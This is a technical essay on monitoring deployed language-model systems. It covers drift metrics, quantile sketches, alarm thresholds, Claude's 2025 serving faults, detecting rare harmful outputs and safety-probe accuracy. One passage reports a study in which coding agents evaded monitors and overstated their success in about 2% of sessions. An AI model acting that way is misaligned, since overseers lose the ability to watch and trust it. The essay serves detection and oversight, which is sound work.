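*Drift* is a change in the distribution of a model's inputs or outputs. It does not prove that the answers have become worse. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, explains that operators use drift as a stand-in for declining accuracy because they often don't know the correct answers while a system is running.

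Model Monitor can test whether two means differ by more than a chosen amount, or it can measure the largest gap between two distribution functions:

D = max |F_A(x) − F_B(x)| over all x

Nigenda and colleagues describe this distance as the largest difference between matching bars of two histograms, but AWS's *Schema for Constraints (constraints.json file)* defines it by the distribution functions, as above. The two definitions can give very different values. Suppose a histogram has 100 bars of 1% each, and 20% of the data moves from the lower half to the upper half, with the change spread evenly across the bars. Each bar changes by only 0.4 percentage points, but the distribution functions differ by 20 points in the middle.

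Consider a model whose output lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 200 tokens. After an update the mean rises to 240.

| Output length x (tokens) | F(x) before | F(x) after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.221 | 0.188 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 0.393 | 0.341 | 0.053 |
| 219 | 0.665 | 0.598 | 0.067 |
| 500 | 0.918 | 0.875 | 0.042 |
| 921 | 0.990 | 0.978 | 0.012 |
| 1,382 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.002 |

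The largest gap is 0.067, at 219 tokens. The example file in AWS's manual sets the threshold at 0.1, so a monitor using that threshold would not report that every output had become 20% longer. The outputs would have to be nearly a third longer for the gap to reach 0.1.

An operator sees only estimates of the two functions. Suppose the estimate for A is never off by more than ε_A, and the estimate for B never by more than ε_B. In the worst case one is too high and the other too low, so at every x the estimated gap differs from the true one by at most ε_A + ε_B. The estimated maximum, D̂, therefore satisfies

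D − (ε_A + ε_B) ≤ D̂ ≤ D + (ε_A + ε_B)

With a rank error of 1% in each sketch, the program could report a value from 0.047 to 0.087 in this example, and two identical data sets could appear to differ by 0.02. With an error of 0.1%, the range narrows to 0.065–0.069. The error limits must hold at all values of x at once, not just for a single estimate.

Chance adds a further difference. If A and B contain n and m independent values from the same distribution, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives a threshold that the gap exceeds only about 5% of the time. The program in Apache DataSketches' *Class KolmogorovSmirnov* adjusts this threshold for the errors of both sketches. By the reasoning above, the adjusted threshold should be

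1.36 · √(1/n + 1/m) + ε_A + ε_B

The threshold for comparing two hours from one instance, with 10,400 outputs in each hour, is 0.019 + 0.02, or 0.039. For two hours from the whole fleet it is 0.0202, nearly all of which comes from the sketches. The 20% increase in length is easy to detect either way, though it remains below AWS's threshold. Nigenda and colleagues point out that with vast amounts of data, the useful question is whether a difference is large enough to matter. Their service also has to handle customers with little traffic, so it considers both chance and the size of the difference.

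The largest gap is a poor measure of change in the tail. In the example, the share of outputs longer than 1,382 tokens rises from 0.10% to 0.32%, but the gap there is only 0.002. If a fraction p of the outputs changes, no gap can exceed p.

Comparing the two tail shares directly is better. Their true ratio is 3.16, and if ReqSketch estimates each share to within 1% of its value, the estimated ratio will fall between 3.10 and 3.23. The DataSketches test does not work with ReqSketch, presumably because it assumes the same error at every rank, but an operator can easily calculate the ratio without it.

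### Detecting a change over time

A monitoring program repeats such comparisons every hour, and each one could raise a false alarm. Lawrence, Michailidis and Nair distinguish between estimating a quantile and detecting a change. This matters here because a summary of the past month hardly changes when the service slows down. The estimate from the latest hour reacts immediately but varies more by chance.

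Lawrence and colleagues suggest an *exponentially weighted moving average* as a compromise:

Z_t = λX_t + (1 − λ)Z_{t−1}

X_t is the quantile estimated from period t alone, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.2, the latest hour has a weight of 20%, the hour before 16%, the one before that 12.8%, and so on. If λ is 1, only the latest hour counts.

They do not specify when to raise an alarm, but a limit follows from the formula. Suppose the hourly estimates vary independently around a mean μ, with standard deviation σ. The variance of Z is then

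λ²σ² · (1 + (1 − λ)² + (1 − λ)⁴ + …) = σ² · λ / (2 − λ)

The operator can raise an alarm when Z exceeds μ by more than L standard deviations of Z, or L · σ · √(λ / (2 − λ)). If the quantile rises by s and stays at the new level, Z rises by an average of s · (1 − (1 − λ)^h) after h hours.

Suppose the 0.99 quantile of response time is normally 20 seconds, with an hourly standard deviation of 1 second, and L is 3. The table shows how many hours pass before the expected value of Z crosses the limit.

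| λ | Alarm limit (s) | Rise of 4 s | Rise of 2 s | Rise of 0.75 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.00 | 1 hour | never | never |
| 0.2 | 21.00 | 2 hours | 4 hours | never |
| 0.05 | 20.48 | 3 hours | 6 hours | 20 hours |

Z will sometimes cross the limit by chance, even where the table lists "never". An average with a small λ detects small, lasting changes but reacts more slowly to large ones. An operator who wants to catch both kinds of change quickly can run two averages, one with a small λ and one with a larger λ.

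Lowering L shortens the delay before an alarm but causes more false alarms. With λ at 0.2, lowering L from 3 to 2 cuts the delay for a 2-second rise from four hours to two. But if the chance variation follows a bell curve, Z exceeds the limit with nothing wrong in about 16 hours a month, up from about one.

A fleet with five metrics, 20 regions and two model versions has 200 such averages. With L at 3, about six of the 4,800 hourly checks in a day would exceed the limit by chance. Raising L to 4 reduces these false alarms to about one a week and delays detection of the 2-second rise by only an hour.

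These figures depend on knowing the normal variation, and Lawrence and colleagues stress that monitoring needs an estimate of it. Neighbouring hours are rarely independent. If the correlation between one hour and the next is 0.5 and halves with each further hour, the standard deviation of Z at λ = 0.2 is 53% higher than the formula gives. A limit meant to be crossed by chance once in 740 hours would then be crossed about once in 40. Traffic also varies with the time of day, so it makes sense to compare each hour with the same hour in earlier weeks.

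Lawrence and colleagues mention two alternatives. One is a CUSUM chart, which adds up deviations from the baseline until the total crosses a limit. The other is to average the distribution functions and then read off the quantile, which can react quite differently from averaging the quantiles themselves. Suppose no request normally takes 60 seconds, and then a fault makes 3% of them take that long. With λ at 0.2, the average of the 0.99 quantiles rises from 20 to 28 seconds in the first hour. In the averaged distribution, 0.6% of requests take 60 seconds after one hour, so the 0.99 quantile is still an ordinary response time. After two hours the share is 1.08%, and the quantile jumps to 60 seconds.

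### Latency and token entropy in language models

Serving software for language models already produces most of the timing data that such alarms need. The sample output in vLLM's *Metrics*, for example, covers 140 requests. The first token arrived within 80 milliseconds for 138 of them and took between 80 and 100 for the other two. Straight-line interpolation puts the 0.99 quantile at 86 milliseconds, but the true value could be anywhere between 80 and 100. The vLLM developers say their bucket edges will need refinement.

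vLLM also divides each request into time spent in the queue, time spent processing the prompt until the first token, and time spent generating the rest. This helps to locate a problem. Longer queues usually mean that there are too few servers for the traffic, while slower prompt processing may just mean that users are sending longer prompts. The tail quantiles of these parts do not add up to the tail quantile of the total, because the request that waited longest need not have had the longest prompt. An operator who wants the total needs a separate record of it.

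In June 2026 Amazon added a ready-made dashboard that shows the time to the first token, the delay between tokens, queue length, tokens per second and the condition of the processors. In *Amazon SageMaker AI Announces New observability capability For Inference Endpoints* (2026), AWS promises that customers will find problems in minutes instead of hours. That may be true of slow responses, but a model can also give bad answers at normal speed.

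Token entropy takes little compute to measure, but so far it tracks answer quality only for some models. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro's estimates had correlations of 0.79 to 0.91 with the judge's average scores for four models. For the other five, the correlations ranged from −0.22 to 0.54, and none was clearly different from zero. Each correlation is based on only 11 categories of conversation, so even the highest has a 95% confidence interval from 0.68 to 0.98. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimates perfectly identified the four categories the judge scored lowest. Adding response length to the estimates barely changed the results, so length does not explain them.

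Memoli Buffa and Del Corro do not know why the method works for some models and fails for others. They tested models with 3 to 20 billion parameters, so an operator of a much larger model would have to test the method again. They also advise retraining the classifier whenever the serving configuration changes, because settings such as the amount of randomness shift the entropy without necessarily changing the quality. This is a weakness because operators would want to detect bad configuration changes.

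The classifier needs several statistics from the same response, so each instance would have to run it before summarising. The average for a category then requires only a sum and a count. A quantile summary could store the full distribution of predicted scores, but its tail would be hard to interpret because predictions for single answers can be weak.

### The Claude faults of August and September 2025

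Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three faults that made some of Claude's answers worse. They show that a serving problem can affect quality for weeks before engineers find the cause.

- From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for an upcoming version with room for a million tokens of input. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A change in load balancing on 29 August made it much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%.
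- From 25 August, a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer.
- A third change, also in late August, triggered a compiler bug that sometimes removed the most likely token from consideration. Anthropic dates this change to 25 August in one place and 26 August in another. The later date fits its overall timeline better.

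Anthropic also reports that the routing error affected at least one message for about 30% of users of Claude Code, its programming tool. This is compatible with the much lower share of requests that were misrouted. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user would have a 30% chance of at least one error after 45 requests. At the rate in the worst hour, the chance would be 29% after two requests. The errors were not independent, however, because a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to return there with the next one. This concentrated the errors on fewer users, who had a worse experience as a result.

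Pooled summaries would probably have missed the routing error in its early weeks. Suppose F is the distribution function for normal requests and G is the one for requests affected by a fault. If the fault affects a fraction p of requests, the pooled distribution function is (1 − p) · F + p · G. Its largest gap from F is p times the largest difference between F and G, so when p is 0.8%, the gap cannot exceed 0.008. That is less than the error allowed in a single KLL sketch with a 1% limit. Even when p is 16%, F and G would have to differ by more than 0.625 for the gap to exceed AWS's threshold of 0.1. If output lengths are exponentially distributed, the affected answers would have to be about seven times as long as normal on average.

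Separate records for each group of servers would have been much more informative. The error sent short prompts to servers meant for very long ones, so a summary of prompt lengths for those servers, or even a count of their short prompts, might have revealed it on the first day.

The other two faults arose on TPU servers. Anthropic also runs Claude on two other kinds of chip, so an operator could compare TPU servers with the others in the same hour. This removes the effect of the time of day, as long as each group receives similar requests. A simple count of answers with characters from an unexpected script might have caught the second fault. Anthropic has since added tests for such characters to its deployment process.

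Entropy alone could have missed the third fault. Suppose the model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.33, whether or not the server then drops the likelier token by mistake. The −log p of the chosen token is more useful. Its average equals the entropy when sampling works correctly, but in this example it rises to 2.30 if the server always drops the likelier token. An operator could compare average −log p with average entropy using only sums and a count. Normal sampling settings create a small difference between the two, so the comparison would need a baseline. The server would also have to record the probabilities before the faulty step.

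Users noticed that something was wrong, but Anthropic found the early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Suppose users complain about 1% of normal answers and 5% of answers to misrouted requests. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall complaint rate rises only to 1.03%. If the hourly rate normally has a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, this is a rise of about a third of a standard deviation. Even with λ at 0.05, the expected moving average would never reach the alarm limit. But in the worst hour, the rate would be 1.64%, more than six standard deviations above normal. Complaints did spike on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, so an alarm is more useful if the same screen shows recent changes to the system.

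Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the error began. Its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), marks all the problems as resolved on 17 September. Privacy controls contributed to the delay by limiting engineers' access to conversations. Summaries contain no text, so engineers could have searched them freely for the affected servers, but would still have needed example answers to see what had gone wrong.

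Test prompts can provide such examples without exposing anyone's conversations, and Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) proposes sending the same prompt many times and grouping the answers by meaning. The distance between two sets of answers is half the sum of the absolute differences between the groups' shares. If one group's share falls from 90% to 80% and another's rises from 10% to 20%, the distance is 0.1. A server can merge the counts for each group exactly, without a sketch.

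The method requires extra model runs, and Garcia-Lorite and Merino warn that it may miss tail events. If a fault spoils one answer in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 runs of a prompt will not show it.

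## Where interpolated tail estimates lose rare harmful outputs

Live traffic contains far more outputs than any set of test prompts, so its tail should include faults that test runs miss. Whether an operator can see these faults depends on the classifier that scores the outputs and the summary that stores the scores. To isolate the effect of the summary, suppose a perfect classifier scores every harmful output above 0.9 and every harmless one lower. Any harmful outputs the operator still can't see must then have been lost in the summary.

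### One record, two harm rates

Suppose a million outputs have a 0.999 quantile of 0.20 and a maximum of 0.98. The harm rate could be one in a million, if only the highest-scoring output is above 0.9, or one in a thousand, if all of the top 1,000 are.

An Incremental Quantile (IQ) record with the 11 levels from the email tests stores nothing between the 0.999 quantile and the maximum. If the other 999,000 scores are the same and the stored quantiles are exact, the two records are identical, and so is everything that a server can compute from them. A straight line from 0.20 to 0.98 gives

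1,000,000 × 0.001 × (0.98 − 0.9) / (0.98 − 0.20) ≈ 103

outputs above 0.9 in both cases. That is about 100 times too many in the first case and about a tenth of the true number in the second.

Other curves give other answers, but each still gives the same answer for both cases.

| Curve between the 0.999 quantile and the maximum | Estimated outputs above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 103 |
| Straight line, log-odds of the scores | 321 |
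| Logit | 1 |
| Logit, log-odds of the scores | 6 |

Logit interpolation happens to be right in the first case because it assumes that high scores thin out quickly. In the second case it misses 999 of the 1,000 harmful outputs.

The scale of the scores matters even when an operator has all the data. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) reports that probabilities from toxicity classifiers can bunch up near their upper limit, so a curve fitted to them gives false readings at high quantiles. It recommends checking how well the curve fits and transforming the scores first, for example to log-odds. An operator with only an IQ record can transform the scores but can't check the fit, because any of these curves passes exactly through the two stored points.

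The record does limit the number of harmful outputs to a range. If a threshold lies between the stored quantiles at levels p₁ and p₂, then at least (1 − p₂) · n and at most (1 − p₁) · n of the n values are above it. In the example, the number of harmful outputs is therefore at most 1,000, and it is at least 1 because the maximum is 0.98. Storing the 0.9999 quantile as well would separate the two cases. It would be below 0.9 in the first, which limits the number to 100, and above 0.9 in the second, which puts the number above 100. Adding a quantile with one more nine, such as 0.99999, narrows the range to a factor of ten at one more level. Similarly, Yu advised in 2006 that a program that has to discard information should keep more detail in the tails, since people watch the extreme quantiles for signs of trouble.

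A KLL sketch with a rank error of 0.1% would not separate the cases either, because its error of 1,000 ranks covers both. In *Rejoinder*, Chambers and colleagues wished for a method that limits the error in the logit of the level, but knew of none. Near the maximum, such a limit is almost the same as a limit on relative rank error, which ReqSketch and the 2026 summary by Domes and Veselý now provide. With a limit of 1%, either would, with high probability, estimate the count above 0.9 as exactly 1 in the first case and between 990 and 1,010 in the second. A t-digest would probably separate the cases too, because its centroids are small near the top, but it offers no guarantee.

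### What the stored maximum proves

The maximum in an IQ record is exact, and merging preserves it, so a merged maximum of 0.98 means at least one output was harmful, while 0.85 means none was.

For a large fleet, the first result is almost certain every day. The merged maximum would be above 0.9 whether the fleet produced 25 harmful outputs a day, the 2,500 in the earlier example, or 250,000.

The maxima of the unmerged records are much more useful. Ten thousand instances send 240,000 hourly records a day, each covering about 10,400 outputs. If harmful outputs occur independently, about 2,487 of those records will have a maximum above 0.9, which is close to the true number of harmful outputs because two rarely fall into the same record. If they do not occur independently, the count is still a lower bound, but it can be far too low. For example, 100 harmful outputs from one instance in the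 same hour add only 1 to the count. The operator has to count the maxima before merging, since a merge keeps only the largest.

### Percentiles of a yes/no label

Some classifiers return only a verdict, which a program can record as 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one. If h is the harm rate, a fraction 1 − h of the labels are 0. By the definition of a quantile, the quantile at level q is then

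- 0 if q ≤ 1 − h
- 1 if q > 1 − h.

At a harm rate of one in a million, every quantile up to level 0.999999 is 0. The 0.999 quantile would still be 0 if the harm rate rose 900-fold, to 0.09%, and would change to 1 only when the rate passed 0.1%. An operator who tracks it learns only whether more than one output in a thousand was harmful.

Interpolation can also produce a false estimate. If an IQ record stores 0 at level 0.999 and 1 at the maximum, interpolation puts 0.1% of the labels above 0. A server would then report 1,000 harmful outputs in a million even if there was only one.

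For such labels the mean is the right statistic, because it equals the harm rate and merges exactly.

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, give a short proof that a limit on the mean of a graded score can allow frequent severe failures. If 1% of outputs are harmful and score 0.95, and the rest score 0, the mean is 0.0095, which passes a test that requires a mean below 0.01. While fine-tuning a model, they instead limit the fraction of safety examples that get worse by more than a set amount. That fraction is the mean of a yes/no label, and limiting it also limits a quantile, because at most 5% of values exceed a threshold exactly when the 0.95 quantile is at or below the threshold.

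Their main experiments tolerated 5%, far above the harm rates that matter in a large deployment. They evaluated the models on 700 harmful prompts, so with one answer to each, even the exact 0.999 quantile would be the worst answer.

### An error that more data does not remove

A record with more levels still has gaps between them, and interpolating across those gaps introduces error. Chambers and colleagues measured this error by simulating a single agent with room for 41 new values and 41 stored quantiles. They drew data from a normal distribution, a log-normal distribution (where the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve) and a beta distribution with a long left tail. For each distribution, they compared IQ's typical error over 1,000 runs with that of exact quantiles from the same data. Both errors are relative to the true distribution, so even exact quantiles have some error from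 chance.

| Setting | Error ratio after 1,000 values | Error ratio after 10,000 values |
|---|---|---|
| Even levels, straight lines: normal, 0.005 quantile | about 4 | about 20 |
| Even levels, straight lines: log-normal, 0.99 quantile | about 15 | about 75 |
| Logit levels, logit interpolation: all three distributions | at most 2 | at most 2 |

Chambers and colleagues attribute the growing ratios to bias. The error of an exact quantile comes from chance and shrinks with the square root of the number of values, so ten times as much data reduces it by a factor of about 3.2. If IQ's error had stayed the same, the ratio for log-normal data would have risen from 15 to about 47. It rose to 75, so IQ's error must have grown by roughly 60%.

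The error arises because the 41 evenly spaced levels include 0.975 and 1 but nothing in between, so the 0.99 quantile has to be interpolated along a straight line between them. The true 0.975 quantile of the log-normal data is 7.1 and the true 0.99 quantile is 10.2. After 1,000 values the maximum is typically about 24, which puts the estimated 0.99 quantile at about 18. After 10,000 values the maximum is typically about 45, and the estimate rises to about 30. More data makes the estimate worse because the line ends at the maximum, which tends to be larger in a longer stream. The simulated error grew more slowly than in this simple calculation, probably because repeated updates had already distorted the stored quantiles after 1,000 values.

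Logit levels shorten that gap, and logit interpolation fills it with a curve that falls off more realistically, but some bias remains. In the log-normal and beta data, the error ratio was lowest at the levels the agent stored and highest midway between them, and this pattern became more pronounced with more data.

In a second simulation, Chambers and colleagues gave the agent room for 1,000 values and 1,000 quantiles and ran it on up to 10 million log-normal values. Over the middle 95% of the distribution, IQ's error was on average about 1% larger than that of exact quantiles, even at the end. At the 0.99 quantile, the ratio of IQ's error to that of exact quantiles rose by 31.5% as the data grew from one million values to 10 million. They considered this acceptable for their application.

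These results are encouraging for response times and output lengths, but they are weak evidence about rare harmful outputs. A log-normal tail is smooth, so the agent can estimate the part it has not stored well from the part it has. Harmful outputs may instead form a separate cluster near 0.95, with few scores between 0.3 and 0.9. The size of that cluster need not depend on the slope of the curve below it, so better interpolation cannot recover the size from points outside the cluster. The agent needs at least one stored level inside it.

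The most extreme quantiles were nearly as accurate as exact ones under all three distributions, because IQ keeps the minimum and maximum. The interpolated estimates are less accurate between the maximum and the next stored level, where most of the outputs in a small harmful cluster would be.

### One faulty instance among a thousand

So far all the outputs came from one stream. Now suppose 1,000 instances each produce 10,000 outputs in roughly an hour. Every instance's 0.999 quantile was about 0.20 before one instance developed a fault that makes 1% of its outputs harmful. Its 100 harmful outputs have scores spread evenly between 0.9 and 1.

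The faulty instance's own 0.999 quantile jumps from 0.20 to about 0.99, because only ten values lie above it and all of them are harmful. The merged data contain 10 million outputs, with 10,000 above the 0.999 quantile. The 100 new harmful outputs displace 100 ordinary ones from this group, so the pooled quantile moves from the 10,000th-highest ordinary score to the 9,900th-highest. If the ordinary scores have an exponential tail, the pooled quantile rises from 0.2000 to 0.2003.

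This would happen with exact quantiles too, because a fault that affects a fraction a of the outputs from one of K equally busy instances changes only a fraction a/K of the pooled data. The affected outputs fill the top of the pooled distribution only above level 1 − a/K, which here is 0.99999. A merged summary that is accurate at that level would show the fault clearly, but one that stores nothing between the 0.999 quantile and the maximum would not. The maximum would not help, because at a normal harm rate of one in a million the pool already contained about ten harmful outputs, so its maximum was already above 0.9.

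The obvious remedy is to compare the instances before pooling them. In another comment on the IQ article, Denby, Landwehr and Meloche (2006) proposed a system in which each agent tests its recent values against the distribution it last reported and sends a sample to the server only if the two differ significantly. This avoids network traffic while nothing changes and notifies the server of a change as soon as possible.

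The agents need to compare the tails of their samples, because tests that compare whole distributions can miss a rare fault. Denby and colleagues suggested the Mann–Whitney U test, which measures how often a value from one sample exceeds a value from the other. Without a fault, the expected share is 50%. If 1% of the outputs move to the top of the range, it becomes 50.5%. With 10,000 values in each sample, the standard error is about 0.4 percentage points, so the test would usually miss the fault. Measuring the largest gap between the two distribution functions would be no better, because the fault raises that gap by at most 0.01, and two healthy samples of this size often differ by more.

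Chambers and colleagues agreed in *Rejoinder* that testing each agent is reasonable if the changes are large enough for a single agent to detect. They pointed out that the part of their software that used IQ was never meant to raise alarms, because a companion system did that. In the original article, they had explained that companies often monitor groups because any one person may use the software too rarely for reliable statistics. An AI instance with 10,000 outputs an hour produces enough data for reliable statistics on its own.

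### The cost in false alarms

Any limit on the 0.999 quantile between, say, 0.5 and 0.9 would catch a fault that affects 1% of an instance's outputs, and would almost never cause a false alarm if the classifier is perfect. Smaller faults are harder to catch. If exactly five of the 10,000 outputs turn harmful, the 0.999 quantile, which is the 11th-largest score, is still only the sixth-largest ordinary score.

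The operator then has to look for a modest rise that could also be due to chance. If the outputs are independent, a limit low enough to catch this fault half the time would also flag about 3% of healthy instances. With 1,000 instances, that is about 30 false alarms an hour. If the operator raises the limit until only one false alarm a day is expected, the chance of catching the fault in any hour falls to about 3.5%. These figures follow from ranks alone, so they do not depend on the shape of the distribution.

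A higher quantile solves this particular problem. The 0.9999 quantile of 10,000 outputs is the second-largest score, and it exceeds 0.9 when at least two outputs are harmful. At a normal harm rate of one in a million, a healthy instance produces two or more harmful outputs in about one hour out of 20,000. The fleet makes 24,000 hourly checks a day, so there would again be about one false alarm a day, but now the operator would catch the fault every time. This is a strong argument for storing levels close to the maximum, but it holds only if the classifier is perfect, because even a few harmless outputs with high scores would fill those top places.

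Real instances also differ when nothing is wrong. One may serve a medical application and another a game, with quite different normal scores. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor that compares recent scores with a fixed reference. Without recalibration on representative data, its false-alarm rate was 5.4 times as high on mixed traffic like that of real deployments. A similar increase would turn 30 false alarms an hour into about 160. The limits should therefore come from each instance's own history, or from other instances serving similar customers.

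Comparing instances can also fail when a fault is spread thinly. Suppose the same 100 harmful outputs come from all 1,000 instances at random, perhaps because of a bad model update. Only about 95 instances then produce any, and the instances' 0.999 quantiles hardly change, but the pooled harm rate has risen from one in a million to 11 in a million. *Rejoinder* acknowledges that testing agents one by one is not enough when the signal is distributed over many of them and hidden in noisy data. Chambers and colleagues suggested that the agents and the server might then need to communicate in both directions.

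The pooled scores could be the same whether the outputs came from one instance or from all of them, so the operator can't use a summary of the pool, however accurate, to decide whether to repair one server or withdraw the model. That decision requires both the merged record and the separate ones.

### A simulation in which the outliers survived pooling

In one simulation, Chambers and colleagues recovered the tail almost perfectly when about 1% of the agents were outliers, with values centred 100 times higher than the others'. Each of the 1,000 agents had 1,000 log-normal values and sent a record of ten quantiles, and the server merged the records using logit interpolation.

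The outlying agents produced the far upper tail, and the server estimated it essentially as accurately as if it had sorted all million values. Elsewhere, the error was less than twice that of exact quantiles, or less than 1.2 times if the server worked with logarithms. Chambers and colleagues rightly call the tail result non-trivial, since every agent had a different distribution.

But their outliers were much easier to find than the faulty instance above. All of an outlying agent's values were high, so its ten quantiles were all high, and the record covered the unusual values in as much detail as any others. Together the outlying agents produced about 1% of the pooled data, while the faulty instance's harmful outputs make up 0.001%.

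The server also covered the tail in detail, storing 1,000 quantiles at levels up to 0.999999, about a third of them above 0.99. The simulation left out one source of error, because each agent's record contained exact quantiles instead of IQ estimates.

The same settings would work fairly well for the faulty instance. The three highest levels in its record are 1, 0.995 and about 0.978. Since 1% of its outputs are harmful, the 0.995 quantile falls inside the harmful cluster, at about 0.95. Logit interpolation from the level below gives about 55 outputs above 0.9, when the true number is 100. The healthy instances have no scores above 0.9, so the merged estimate would also be about 55, apart from any error in the server's own updates.

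But if only ten of the instance's outputs were harmful, the 0.995 quantile would be an ordinary score. Only the record's maximum would then fall inside the cluster, and the estimate would be about 1. A server with 1,000 quantiles cannot recover detail missing from a ten-quantile record.

### Tests on real harm scores

No published experiment seems to have measured how well a mergeable quantile summary recovers rare harmful outputs, though tools for this kind of monitoring exist. LangKit, a software package from WhyLabs, computes toxicity scores and the similarity of prompts to known jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training. According to WhyLabs' *langkit api*, LangKit works with the logging library whylogs. The records whylogs produces describe distributions and can be merged, according to the software directory Scaladex. But these features don't show that the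 tails of those records are accurate enough to find one output in a million.

Leong's study comes closest. It used four safety classifiers and five kinds of change in the incoming prompts. The monitor kept the latest 100 or 200 scores and raised an alarm if the largest gap between their distribution function and the reference exceeded a threshold. In 86.8% of 800 runs, it raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without the change. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm came after about 40 prompts on average.

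The changes were drastic, though, with harmless prompts giving way to a stream of mostly harmful ones. Leong notes that the study measures detection of an artificial change in scores, not of a decline in a classifier's accuracy. If one item in a million were harmful, 9,999 of every 10,000 windows of 100 scores would contain no harmful items. The monitor also stored raw scores, so the experiment did not test a summary.

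Deng, Zollo and colleagues (2025), in *QuEst*, looked directly at the upper tail of toxicity scores. They gave eight language models prompts designed to provoke toxic answers and estimated the average toxicity of the worst 25% of responses. A large model scored a small sample of the responses, and a smaller, less reliable model scored 2,000 others. Their estimate is

λ · Q(small model, many responses) + Q(large model, few responses) − λ · Q(small model, few responses)

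where Q is the average over the worst 25%, and λ sets how much weight the small model receives. The last term removes the small model's consistent errors, which the few responses with both scores reveal. For the model whose results they plotted, the estimate was consistently closer to the truth than one from the large model's scores alone. It also ranked the eight models more accurately.

An average over the tail has an advantage over a single quantile because it depends on every value above the cut-off. In the example with a million outputs, the average of the top 1,000 scores is above 0.9 if all are harmful, and could be little more than 0.20 if only one is. But the program has to compute this average from the scores themselves, because a straight-line estimate from the IQ record gives 0.59 in both cases. The worst 25% is also a very large tail, and Deng and colleagues did not use a one-pass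 summary.

*SHARP* (2026) also uses statistics that emphasise the worst cases, based on harm scores from three language models acting as judges. It uses a fixed set of prompts rather than live traffic.

Researchers could test this directly without generating new harmful outputs at scale. They could take 10 million scored responses from ordinary use, add 10, 100 or 1,000 responses with known high scores, and either assign the added responses to one simulated instance or spread them across all instances. They could then merge the summaries and compare the estimated number of responses scoring above 0.9 with the number they had added.

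## Harm scores, false alarms and exact counts

Real classifiers miss some harmful outputs and flag many harmless ones. Suppose a fleet produces 10 million outputs a day, of which 10 are harmful, and a classifier flags 90% of the harmful outputs and 0.1% of the rest. On an average day it flags 9 harmful outputs and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one in every 1,100 flagged outputs is harmful.

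About one score in a thousand lies above the classifier's threshold, so the threshold is very close to the 0.999 quantile. Harmless outputs determine where that quantile lies, so doubling the number of harmful outputs would move it up by only nine places among some 10,000 harmless scores.

The number of flags is hardly more informative. If outputs are independent, the daily count has a standard deviation of about 100, the square root of 10,000, and doubling the harmful outputs adds only 9 flags. Harmful outputs would have to increase from 10 to about 344 to raise the count by three standard deviations, or 300 flags. Adding up the flags over many days helps only slowly, because the extra flags grow in proportion to time and the chance variation grows with the square root of time. A doubling would take about 1,100 days to raise the total by three standard deviations.

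Even this assumes that the classifier's error rates stay constant for three years. If users start asking about a new topic and the classifier flags 0.11% of harmless outputs instead of 0.1%, the daily count rises by 1,000, the same increase that an extra 1,100 harmful outputs a day would cause.

Let h be the harm rate, r the *recall* (the fraction of harmful outputs that the classifier flags) and f the *false-alarm rate* (the fraction of harmless outputs that it flags). The fraction of flags that are correct, known as the *precision*, is

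h · r / (h · r + (1 − h) · f)

The same classifier can look excellent or useless depending on h.

| Harm rate | Harmful outputs flagged, per 10 million | Harmless outputs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900,000 | 9,000 | 99% |
| 1% | 90,000 | 9,900 | 90% |
| 0.01% | 900 | 9,999 | 8% |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |

Tests of classifiers usually contain about as much harmful material as harmless, so the precision they report is a poor guide to precision on live traffic. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service in English, Ukrainian and a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian, also gives precision at assumed harm rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. It calculates these figures cautiously, using the lower confidence limit for recall and the upper one for the false-alarm rate. Otherwise the precision would be 100% wherever the test happened to produce no false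 alarms. This is good practice, but even the lowest assumed rate, 1%, is 10,000 times as high as a rate of one in a million.

Some misbehaviour is that common. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe cases of agents evading monitors in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, and of agents misrepresenting their success in another 2% or so. At a rate of 2%, 95% of the example classifier's flags would be correct, and an operator could track the problem with an ordinary percentile. If the misbehaviour occurred once in a million sessions, the classifier's false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in a thousand to about one in a million for half its flags to be correct.

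### How accurate current monitors are

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Some were Gemini models that classified the prompt directly. Others were *probes*, small classifiers that use the internal activations of the model already processing the prompt, so they add very little computation. To choose a probe's threshold, the team gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack, because attacks are rare.

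| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% |
| Probe chosen for further tests | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Probe that uses only the highest-scoring tokens | 1.9% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 0.0% |

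The last two rows show the weaknesses of using a mean or a maximum within a single prompt. The long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, so a short attack barely changed the mean. A probe that uses the highest score detects the attack, but with so many tokens, harmless code usually produces a high score too. The chosen probe averages scores over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest of those averages.

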